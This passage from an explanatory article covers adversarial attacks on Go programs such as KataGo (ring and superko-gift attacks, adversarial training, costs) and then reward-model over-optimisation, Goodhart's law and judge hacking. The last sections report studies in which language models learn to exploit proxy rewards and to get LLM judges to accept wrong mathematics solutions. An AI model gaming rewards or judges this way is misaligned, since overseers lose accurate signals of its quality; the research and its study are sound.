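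The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that chess engines are safe, because KataGo would have looked just as safe before 2022. Stockfish and Leela are free to download, so researchers could train an adversary against either one in the same way.

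## Why do Go networks misjudge a ring of stones?

KataGo's network rates a doomed ring as safe. David Wu, who created the program, thinks this happens because the network counts the ring's liberties and eyes several times over. Wang and colleagues present this as Wu's hypothesis, and Wu has said he is more than 70% confident in the general idea.

### Counting along a row and around a ring

The KataGo networks of 2022 were convolutional, so information moved only one point per layer, including diagonally. KataGo also has components that pool information from the whole board, as Wu explains in the interview with Go Magic, but a whole-board total does not show which liberties belong to which group.

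Such a network could judge a long group by passing a running count of liberties along its stones. At each stone, the network adds the adjacent liberties to the count from the neighbour on one side and passes the sum to the neighbour on the other. If the group has ends, the count stops there and the total is correct. A ring has no end, so the count keeps going round and the network adds the same liberties again.

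Take 16 stones with four liberties in all, one beside every fourth stone. The table follows the count that arrives at one particular stone, which is the last in line when the stones form a row:

| Layers | Stones in a row | Stones in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 31 | 4 | 8 |
| 47 | 4 | 12 |

After 15 layers, the count has covered every stone once and both totals are correct. After 31, it has covered the ring twice. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of layers, enough to cover a ring this size twice. The real calculation must be messier, because training adjusts each layer's weights separately.

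A programmer would prevent the double counting by keeping a list of the stones already visited. The network would have to carry a similar record from layer to layer, which would take up more of its capacity and be harder to learn.

One difficulty for the hypothesis is that KataGo's network receives liberty counts as an input, so it shouldn't need to work them out. Wu responds that the network probably tracks something less literal, such as how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. The network also has to count eyes, and Wu expects the same mistake there. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, so counting one eye twice could make the network evaluate the ring as certain to survive.

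Go networks don't misjudge small rings. The eight stones around a one-point eye also form a loop, but two layers are enough to carry information between any two of them, so the network can recognise the whole shape at once. These shapes are also extremely common in training, and counting eyes depends on recognising them.

### What happens when the ring is broken

KataGo solves many problems in which one group is trapped inside another. Wu argues that this is consistent with his explanation because those problems don't contain a large ring. He edited positions that KataGo had misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer formed a closed ring but the stones inside were still trapped, and KataGo no longer misjudged them. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or mostly between it and the trapped stones.

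However, the ring may not have to be complete. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team found positions where KataGo still seemed to treat the stones as a ring even though one was missing. This fits the hypothesis if the network also counts across small gaps that the player could close at any time, as human players do when they judge whether stones are connected.

Wu also tried ring positions on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, which were trained independently of KataGo, and all three misjudged them badly. The adversary therefore probably won few games against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero because it was worse at luring them into rings, not because they judged rings better. The shared fault rules out a bug specific to KataGo, but it doesn't identify the cause, because all these programs combined convolutional networks with training by self-play.

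Double counting explains why a network would overrate a ring, but networks also underrate some rings. A post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go server's forum, argues that errors on rings go both ways, as they do with ladders, because the network has not learned the concept. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb that would lead a network to underrate a ring. The rule is that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill. The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, whose two eyes both look false. Its stones form two chains that together make a loop, and each chain touches both eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once to capture either chain, so the group lives.

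### Layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board.

The researchers prepared three pairs of positions. They constructed one pair themselves, took another from a game that a team member played against KataGo, and adapted the third from one of the adversary's games. Within each pair, they recoloured or moved one or two stones so that only one position had a complete ring. The change didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group, and it altered the score by at most a point. In the first two pairs, many versions of the network still gave the two positions very different evaluations.

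The activations for the two positions were fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the third, where the ring was safe anyway. As a control, Wang and colleagues changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken and found nothing unusual in these channels.

They also compared successive versions of the network on a single ring position. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of training games from positions with rings. Versions from before that change differed little from the network under attack, but a later version differed strongly at layer 26, in the same channels. Training on rings had therefore changed the network's response in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

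This locates an effect of the ring but not its cause. The old and new versions already differed noticeably by layers 21 and 22, and Wang and colleagues warn that the channels at layer 26 may not be the source of the problem. A channel that changes over the whole board might only reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, which an earlier miscount had already distorted. The study also does not show that any channel counts liberties or eyes. A stronger test would alter these channels directly and check whether the evaluation changes, as Sandmann and colleagues did with signals in a chess network. Wang and colleagues suggest such interventions as a next step.

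### Why training leaves the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in 1,000. He says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years. Even then, the ring often has enough real eyes or liberties to live, so a network that overcounts them still correctly judges the ring alive.

This puts little pressure on the network, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a large ring, the ring is on the board for a quarter of the game, and the shortcut misjudges it half the time. The shortcut then fails in one position out of 8,000. If a correct method used so much capacity that the network misjudged one more ordinary position in every 5,000, its average error would rise, and training would favour the shortcut.

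KataGo's later training supports the claim that rings had been too rare. The developers began starting some training games from ring positions, and two months later, when such games made up a few tenths of a percent of the total, the network judged many rings very differently. If rings had already been that common in self-play, the network would presumably have learned more about them earlier.

Ordinary Go gives the network plenty of practice at capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, but that skill doesn't seem to carry over to rings. The outcome of a race depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are, and whether a ko or a third group is involved. If six such features had three possible values each, there would be 729 kinds of race. If one in every thousand self-play games contained a ring, a million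 games would supply 1,000 rings, or fewer than two of each kind on average.

A person needs far fewer examples than the network does. Someone who already understands capturing races only has to learn that going round a loop creates no new liberties or eyes, and can then apply everything else they know. Wu says in the interview that people usually learn this quickly once someone explains it, while the network seems to need examples of a great many combinations.

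### The gift error

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a different error, which an adversary used to win most of its games against a KataGo network from late 2023 at a modest search setting. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture.

The simplified case below uses three neighbouring points in a row. The adversary's stones surround points 1 and 2 on their other sides, and KataGo's surround point 3:

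| Stage | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo plays point 1 | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
| Adversary plays point 3 and captures two stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| KataGo would play point 2 and capture one stone | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position. Positional superko, the version of the rule used in these games, forbids that. In the adversary's games, KataGo can't recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life and KataGo loses far more than two stones.

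Whether the recapture is legal depends on the version of superko. Situational superko forbids a repeated board only if the same player is to move. KataGo is to move in the first row and the adversary in the last, so situational superko would allow the recapture. Wu found that the network's raw output in positions like this didn't change when he changed the superko rule.

His explanation is again that the exception is too rare. In more than 99.9% of positions, the version of superko affects neither the best move nor the result. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves that makes the recapture legal. The network has therefore been trained on many examples in which the gift was harmless and hardly any in which it was disastrous.

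Tseng and colleagues find the error strange, partly because one of the network's inputs marks moves that superko forbids. But the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones, so the input can't yet mark it when KataGo makes the gift. Tseng and colleagues also point out that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal. Wu's account explains why the network evaluates the gift as safe, but not why KataGo chooses it. KataGo may be so far ahead by then that it rates useful and pointless moves almost equally.

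With both the ring and the gift, the network uses a shortcut that works in nearly all its training positions but fails in a class of positions that a person can describe in a sentence. The forum thread contrasts this with image classifiers, which can fail because of noise patterns that mean nothing to a person. A moderate search can discover the problem with the gift, which goes wrong within two or three moves. Search helps much less with a ring, which can be lost several moves before it is captured.

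### Convolution, self-play or neural networks in general?

Wu's original account attributed much of the problem to convolution, in which information travels from neighbour to neighbour. A transformer links distant points directly, but Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer network and found that it also lost to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The network's design may still affect how serious the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolution with transformer layers misjudged rings less severely than a purely convolutional one, though it still made errors.

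This result doesn't rule out a broader version of Wu's idea. A transformer also has to work out which stones are connected and avoid counting the same eye twice. If rings are rare in the training games, training does little to teach either a transformer or a convolutional network to do this properly.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. Because both sides share the error, few games show that a ring can die. But self-play can't be the only reason such examples are rare. Large rings are also rare in professional games, so a network trained on those would have few examples to learn from.

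Neural networks in general are harder to rule out as the cause, because every top Go program uses one. Evidence from a simpler game, Chomp, suggests that the training signal can matter more than what the network is able to represent. In Chomp, players take turns biting squares from a chocolate bar, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu) found that an AlphaZero-style program played Chomp well but didn't consistently follow the mathematical rule for perfect play. When correct moves from an exact solution were added to its training, it played whole games perfectly on a 10×11 board. Adding correct moves also improved its play in Connect Four, but did not make it perfect.

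## Can the Go weakness be trained away?

If Go networks misjudge rings because rings are rare in their training games, the obvious remedy is to add more. KataGo's developers have done this since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks and two defences of their own: training KataGo through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and building a Go program around a transformer. The original cyclic adversary won few or no games against any of these programs, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

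### Adding rings to KataGo's training

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides from there, and its network trained on the results. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, the developers also added cyclic positions that online players had found. The share of games that began from these positions later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

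The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but it could not beat the networks trained on rings. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, against a network that had five months of ring training, and it won 47%. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
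|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

For the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, hoping it would find something else, and it found the two-stone gift. They estimate that this KataGo network becomes superhuman at 64 visits, so the attack was beating a superhuman program at 512 visits.

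In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 network with an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won more often than the previous ring adversary had.

The adversary's 9% share of compute overstates how much this last attack needed, because it includes all the training of the 2023 adversary that the attack started from. The additional training took only about 290 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). KataGo's developers had used about 18,400 GPU-days on their program since they began adding rings, though nearly all of that went to ordinary self-play. Someone who already has a working attack can therefore update it with little compute.

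In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges "the vast majority" of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. If the network judged 95% of ring positions correctly, a new adversary could still win most games by learning to reach the other 5%.

The defended networks also fail a test based on human skill. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and reliably get a much better result. An observer who knows how the game will go may choose that point, but the person taking over gets no hints. KataGo fails because an amateur could save a ring by capturing the stones trapped inside it and avoid the gift by connecting the two stones. A human expert also managed to carry out the attacks against the defended networks.

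Players who download unofficial KataGo networks may not get the latest fixes for blind spots. KataGo's page of extra networks includes one that competitive users trained privately in 2024. As of April 2025, it was probably as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, but according to the page it may lack the newer fixes. A rating from normal games would not show whether they are missing.

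### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers can add a new kind of ring to its training only after someone has found it. Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new attacks. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. To preserve KataGo's general skill, they had it play only 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

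KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary when it searched 256 positions per move. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play very weak Go, and it remained vulnerable when it searched only a few positions. The final version still beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds, because its training data included games from previous rounds.

The ninth adversary then trained against this final version and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and the earlier adversaries it built on took 26% as much compute as training the final KataGo network.

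All nine adversaries used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position, the stones around it and especially the group trapped inside. The ninth tended to trap a very small group. People find these differences minor and can defend against each version about equally well, but what KataGo's network learned about one version did not carry over to the next.

The experiment also shows that a weak attack can make a defence look successful. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the KataGo versions they trained to beat. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped after one of those rounds, they might have concluded that KataGo was becoming robust. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier KataGo versions too, even when those versions searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training.

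A real attacker would not have access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the final version alone. They started again from the early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. The new adversary still found a ring attack, this time with a long ring and many stones that either side could capture on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network. After 500 GPU-days of training, it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

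But this adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. Another adversary, trained from the finished original adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed at high visits. Against the undefended KataGo, the original adversary had quickly gone from winning at low visits to winning at high visits. Nine rounds of training therefore seem to have made KataGo harder to attack when it searches deeply, though the ninth adversary shows that successful attacks still existed.

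This protection made the network weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network that the experiment started from won 66% of its games against the final defended version when each used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Go doesn't require this tradeoff in principle, because perfect play would beat both normal opponents and adversaries, but a network has limited capacity and training time. KataGo's developers use far fewer ring games, partly because they prioritize normal strength more.

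### How much extra search helps

A program might be able to make up for a network's remaining errors by searching more. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits means doubling the search four times. From the adversaries' win rates, the Elo formula gives the average benefit of each doubling:

| Defended KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
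| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 70 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 37 |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 30 |

According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling a program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points in games between KataGo networks. The estimate is based on games with several hundred playouts per move, and doubling usually helps less as the search grows, so the comparison is rough. Tseng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring how quickly KataGo improves with more search against a copy of itself whose search is held fixed. None of the defended programs improved nearly as fast against the strongest adversaries.

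Search works much better against the gift attack and the separately trained ring adversary, so these two attacks are a minor concern for someone who always runs KataGo with many visits per move. The larger ring attack is more serious because it still wins most games when KataGo examines 65,536 positions before every move.

### A different kind of network

Another possible defence is to replace the convolutional network with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type designed for images, entirely on games it played against itself. They estimate that it matches the top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

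The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without any training against it. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, although the original adversary had needed a board of at least 12×12 to beat KataGo.

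*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the transformer made several mistakes in the Flying Dagger opening in one of the professional games. Its training data lacked the positions that KataGo's developers had added by hand, and changing the architecture did not remove the need for them.

The transformer had much less training than KataGo, so a larger one might do better. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

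*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports more encouraging results for ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The experiment compared a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block convolutional network, both trained on a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem.

The researchers took 24 recorded games between the original adversary and KataGo and restarted each from a point where a ring had already formed. Each network then played 30 games from each position against the same adversary. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

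ResTNet also predicted more accurately who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game. On a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. If these figures are averages over the stones in the ring, always predicting 0, which represents complete uncertainty, would give an error of 1. ResTNet was therefore no better on average than this baseline, and the convolutional network was confidently wrong about many rings.

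These results do not show that ResTNet would withstand an attack designed for it. The adversary had trained against KataGo, and nobody trained a new one against ResTNet. Training KataGo on ring positions had also stopped the original adversary, but a retrained version soon won again. The 720 games came from only 24 positions, all with rings that had fooled a convolutional network, and ResTNet might have trouble with other kinds of rings.

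The convolutional network learned only from human games and still lost most of its games from the ring positions, which suggests that replacing self-play with human games is not enough to fix the problem.

### KataGo's 2026 transformers

KataGo has now switched to transformers. According to its release notes, a May 2026 release added experimental code for training them, but the engine could not yet use them to play. Version 1.17.0, on July 29, was the first official release that could play using transformers. On August 25, the developers added the first transformers to KataGo's main training run and began switching self-play to them. The strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's training site is now a transformer.

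The developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. In September they added that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers. These statements are about general strength, and the site doesn't report how well the new networks evaluate rings.

A search found no published test of these networks on ring positions, and no adversary trained against them. They may well misjudge fewer rings than the older networks. If the main run still includes ring positions, the new networks combine a defence based on training data with one based on architecture, which Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. But each defence failed on its own against a new adversary, so there is little reason to assume the combination is secure before someone has trained an adversary against it.

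Such a test could use Tseng and colleagues' method and train one of the existing ring adversaries against a fixed copy of the new network, gradually raising the number of visits. A high win rate for the adversary would show that the new network still has the weakness. A low win rate would be harder to interpret, because three of the nine adversaries in the earlier experiment did badly against versions of KataGo that a later adversary could beat.

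### Why finding attacks costs more than fixing them

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The nine adversaries took about 5,100 GPU-days beyond the original adversary's training, which implies a little under 300 for all nine defences. When KataGo trains against an existing adversary, each game shows it a weakness the adversary has already found. The adversary has to discover a new weakness, and its training games take a lot of compute because KataGo runs a search at every turn. Raising KataGo's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train the attack.

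Despite this ratio, defenders don't necessarily have the advantage, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them must use enough compute to find them all. Another 100 rounds might not be enough, and at the average for the nine rounds they would take about 60,000 GPU-days, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train the May 2024 KataGo network from the start.

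Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this minimum, because someone might find a method that needs less compute. Each successful attack sets such a limit, equal to the compute it used. The compute used to train the program itself is another upper limit, since repeating that training should produce an equally strong player that wins about half its games against the original. The successful attacks on KataGo's official networks used far less, 6% to 13% of KataGo's training compute.

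The defences did make KataGo harder to attack at high visits. They also made the known attacks useless to anyone who can't train a new adversary or learn a new variant by hand. Judging most rings correctly may be enough for someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, but it isn't enough for a program that has to face opponents looking for its errors.

### Defences nobody has tested on this problem

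Training against attacks would be more practical if they took less computation to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training, which alters a network's internal signals to provoke errors and then trains the network to play well despite the changes. This removes the need to find a complete game that leads to each error. But an altered signal may not correspond to any position that can arise on the board, so the network could learn to resist disturbances that never occur and still misjudge rings of stones in real games.

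Another suggestion is to train against a population of opponents. In each round, a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) finds the mixture of existing players that is hardest for the others to beat, trains a new player against that mixture and adds the new player to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper, then scissors, after which the best mixture is the equilibrium.

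Like the cyclic adversary, each new PSRO player in Go would train only to beat a fixed opponent, so it could discover rings that ordinary self-play misses. But it would also have to find the attack, which was the compute-heavy part of the nine-round experiment. A population helps most if it makes the adversaries more varied, so that the program learns about more than one kind of ring in each round.

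Methods that aim directly for an equilibrium would avoid training a separate attacker. DeepNash, a DeepMind program for Stratego, learns through self-play with a penalty for moving too far from a periodically updated reference strategy. The penalty helps keep the program from cycling through counter-strategies. DeepNash shows that this approach can work in a game whose tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. It is less clear whether it would fix the weakness involving rings, because cycling is only one possible cause of exploitable play, and the program's own games would still need to include enough rings for it to learn how they work.

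A program could also keep learning while people use it. The adversaries in these experiments played huge numbers of training games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. If KataGo updated its network after suspicious losses, an adversary would have to keep finding new attacks as the old ones stopped working. KataGo's developers already do this slowly by adding newly discovered positions to the training data. Continuous updates could work for a program that runs only on its owner's servers, where the owner can see repeated attempts to exploit it. They would help KataGo less, because anyone can download the network and train against a fixed copy in private. A person who has learned the finished attack may then need only one game to use it.

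## What happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model?

The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, but no rule can score an essay or a piece of advice. Developers therefore train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then adjust the language model to raise the score the reward model gives its answers. The answers improve up to a point, after which they get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

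### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The labels come from people or from another AI system. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two such numbers into the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

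P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the function from NNUE training that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Elo formula has the same form on a different scale.

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the predicted chance that the judge chooses A is σ(0.8) = 69%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's choice, which is 0.37 if the judge chose A and 1.17 if the judge chose B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

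### Two ways to use the score

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged but takes n times as much computation per answer. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making high-scoring answers more likely. To keep it from drifting too far, developers usually maximise

average score − λ · KL(new model, starting model)

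The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. An answer that is now 20 times as likely contributes log 20, or about 3.0. If λ is 0.1, this lowers the answer's score by 0.3 points.

Best-of-n sampling also moves the distribution of answers, by an amount that has an exact formula:

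KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL by ranking every answer the starting model might give by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n answers has rank u with density n · u^(n−1), which is also how many times more likely that rank is than for a random answer. The KL is the average log of this ratio for the best answer. Since log u averages −1/n for the best answer, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. For large n, taking ten times as many samples adds about 2.3 to the KL.

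### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

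They set the gold score of the starting model's answers to zero on average and measured distance as d = √KL. The gold score then followed two simple formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

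| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.998 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The result changes very little near its peak, so stopping at 100 answers is almost as good as stopping at the best number.

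Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL of about 20. The formula can't be right close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

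### What changes the peak

Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β fell as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not raise it.

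The size of the language model had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger model was therefore no quicker to exploit the proxy's errors. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train stronger models with the same evaluator, but the experiment covered only two model sizes, neither of them capable by current standards.

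The widely used KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL. It made the score level off sooner, as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What a gold model leaves out

Using a gold model makes experiments affordable, but it means treating the gold score as the truth. One of the paper's sample prompts, which asks for something that is full of holes but still holds water, shows the problem. The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado, which the proxy rated at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model rated it at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

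The measured curves therefore include the proxy's errors in predicting the gold model's scores, but not the gold model's errors in predicting people's judgements or people's errors about what is good for them. The proxy and gold models also came from the same family, so they may share mistakes, which would make the proxy look more reliable than it is. In real use, over-optimisation could start earlier than these experiments suggest.

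### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument treats training as selection among answers whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Picking the best of N answers would give a gain of at most about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of those answers relevant to a new prompt. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K), regardless of the data.

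Whichever limit is lower applies. The developer could safely optimise further if K is much smaller than log M, but if K is much larger, the extra optimisation can only exploit errors. The paper's upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as much data justifies drawing roughly three to ten times as many samples in best-of-n sampling. If p is close to 1, increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

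Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The tests used neither human labels nor actual reinforcement learning, though one method approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers.

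### Different causes of error

This kind of failure is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies such failures by cause, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when optimisation selects answers partly for the noise in their scores, which causes the optimiser's curse. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then on average a high score overstates an answer's quality, but a higher score still means a better answer. This kind of error therefore can't by itself explain why the gold score eventually falls.

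El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure depends on how often it makes very large errors. If such errors are common enough, extreme scores come mainly from them, and further optimisation can become harmful rather than just useless.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the training distribution. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit. The language model then writes answers much longer than any in the data, where longer is no longer better. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline in their experiments. They link it to β, and selection on noise to α. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the extremal kind harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply once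 optimisation goes far enough. A developer can use ordinary answers to estimate random error and correct for it, but can learn little from them about what happens outside their range.

Another kind is causal. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, making an answer longer without adding information raises its score but not its quality.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own that deliberately exploits the measure. Reinforcement learning can find a reward model's errors without that intent, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberate exploitation, and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

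### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask a language model to judge answers directly, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Averaging several scores for the same answer reduces the noise but not the bias, which training can exploit.

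Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges on school mathematics problems, where the true answers are known. Two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained for at least 150 steps to convince a judge that their solutions were correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the smaller model on problems it had not trained on:

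| Judge | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 150 steps | Solutions accepted at start | Accepted after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 33% | 11% | 60% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 33% | 21% | 59% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33% | 30% | 60% | 88% |
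| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |

In a typical failure, a fluent solution got every step right except the last sum. The judges already accepted many wrong solutions before training, and training made such solutions more common. This differs from Gao and colleagues' experiments, where answers first improved clearly and then got worse.

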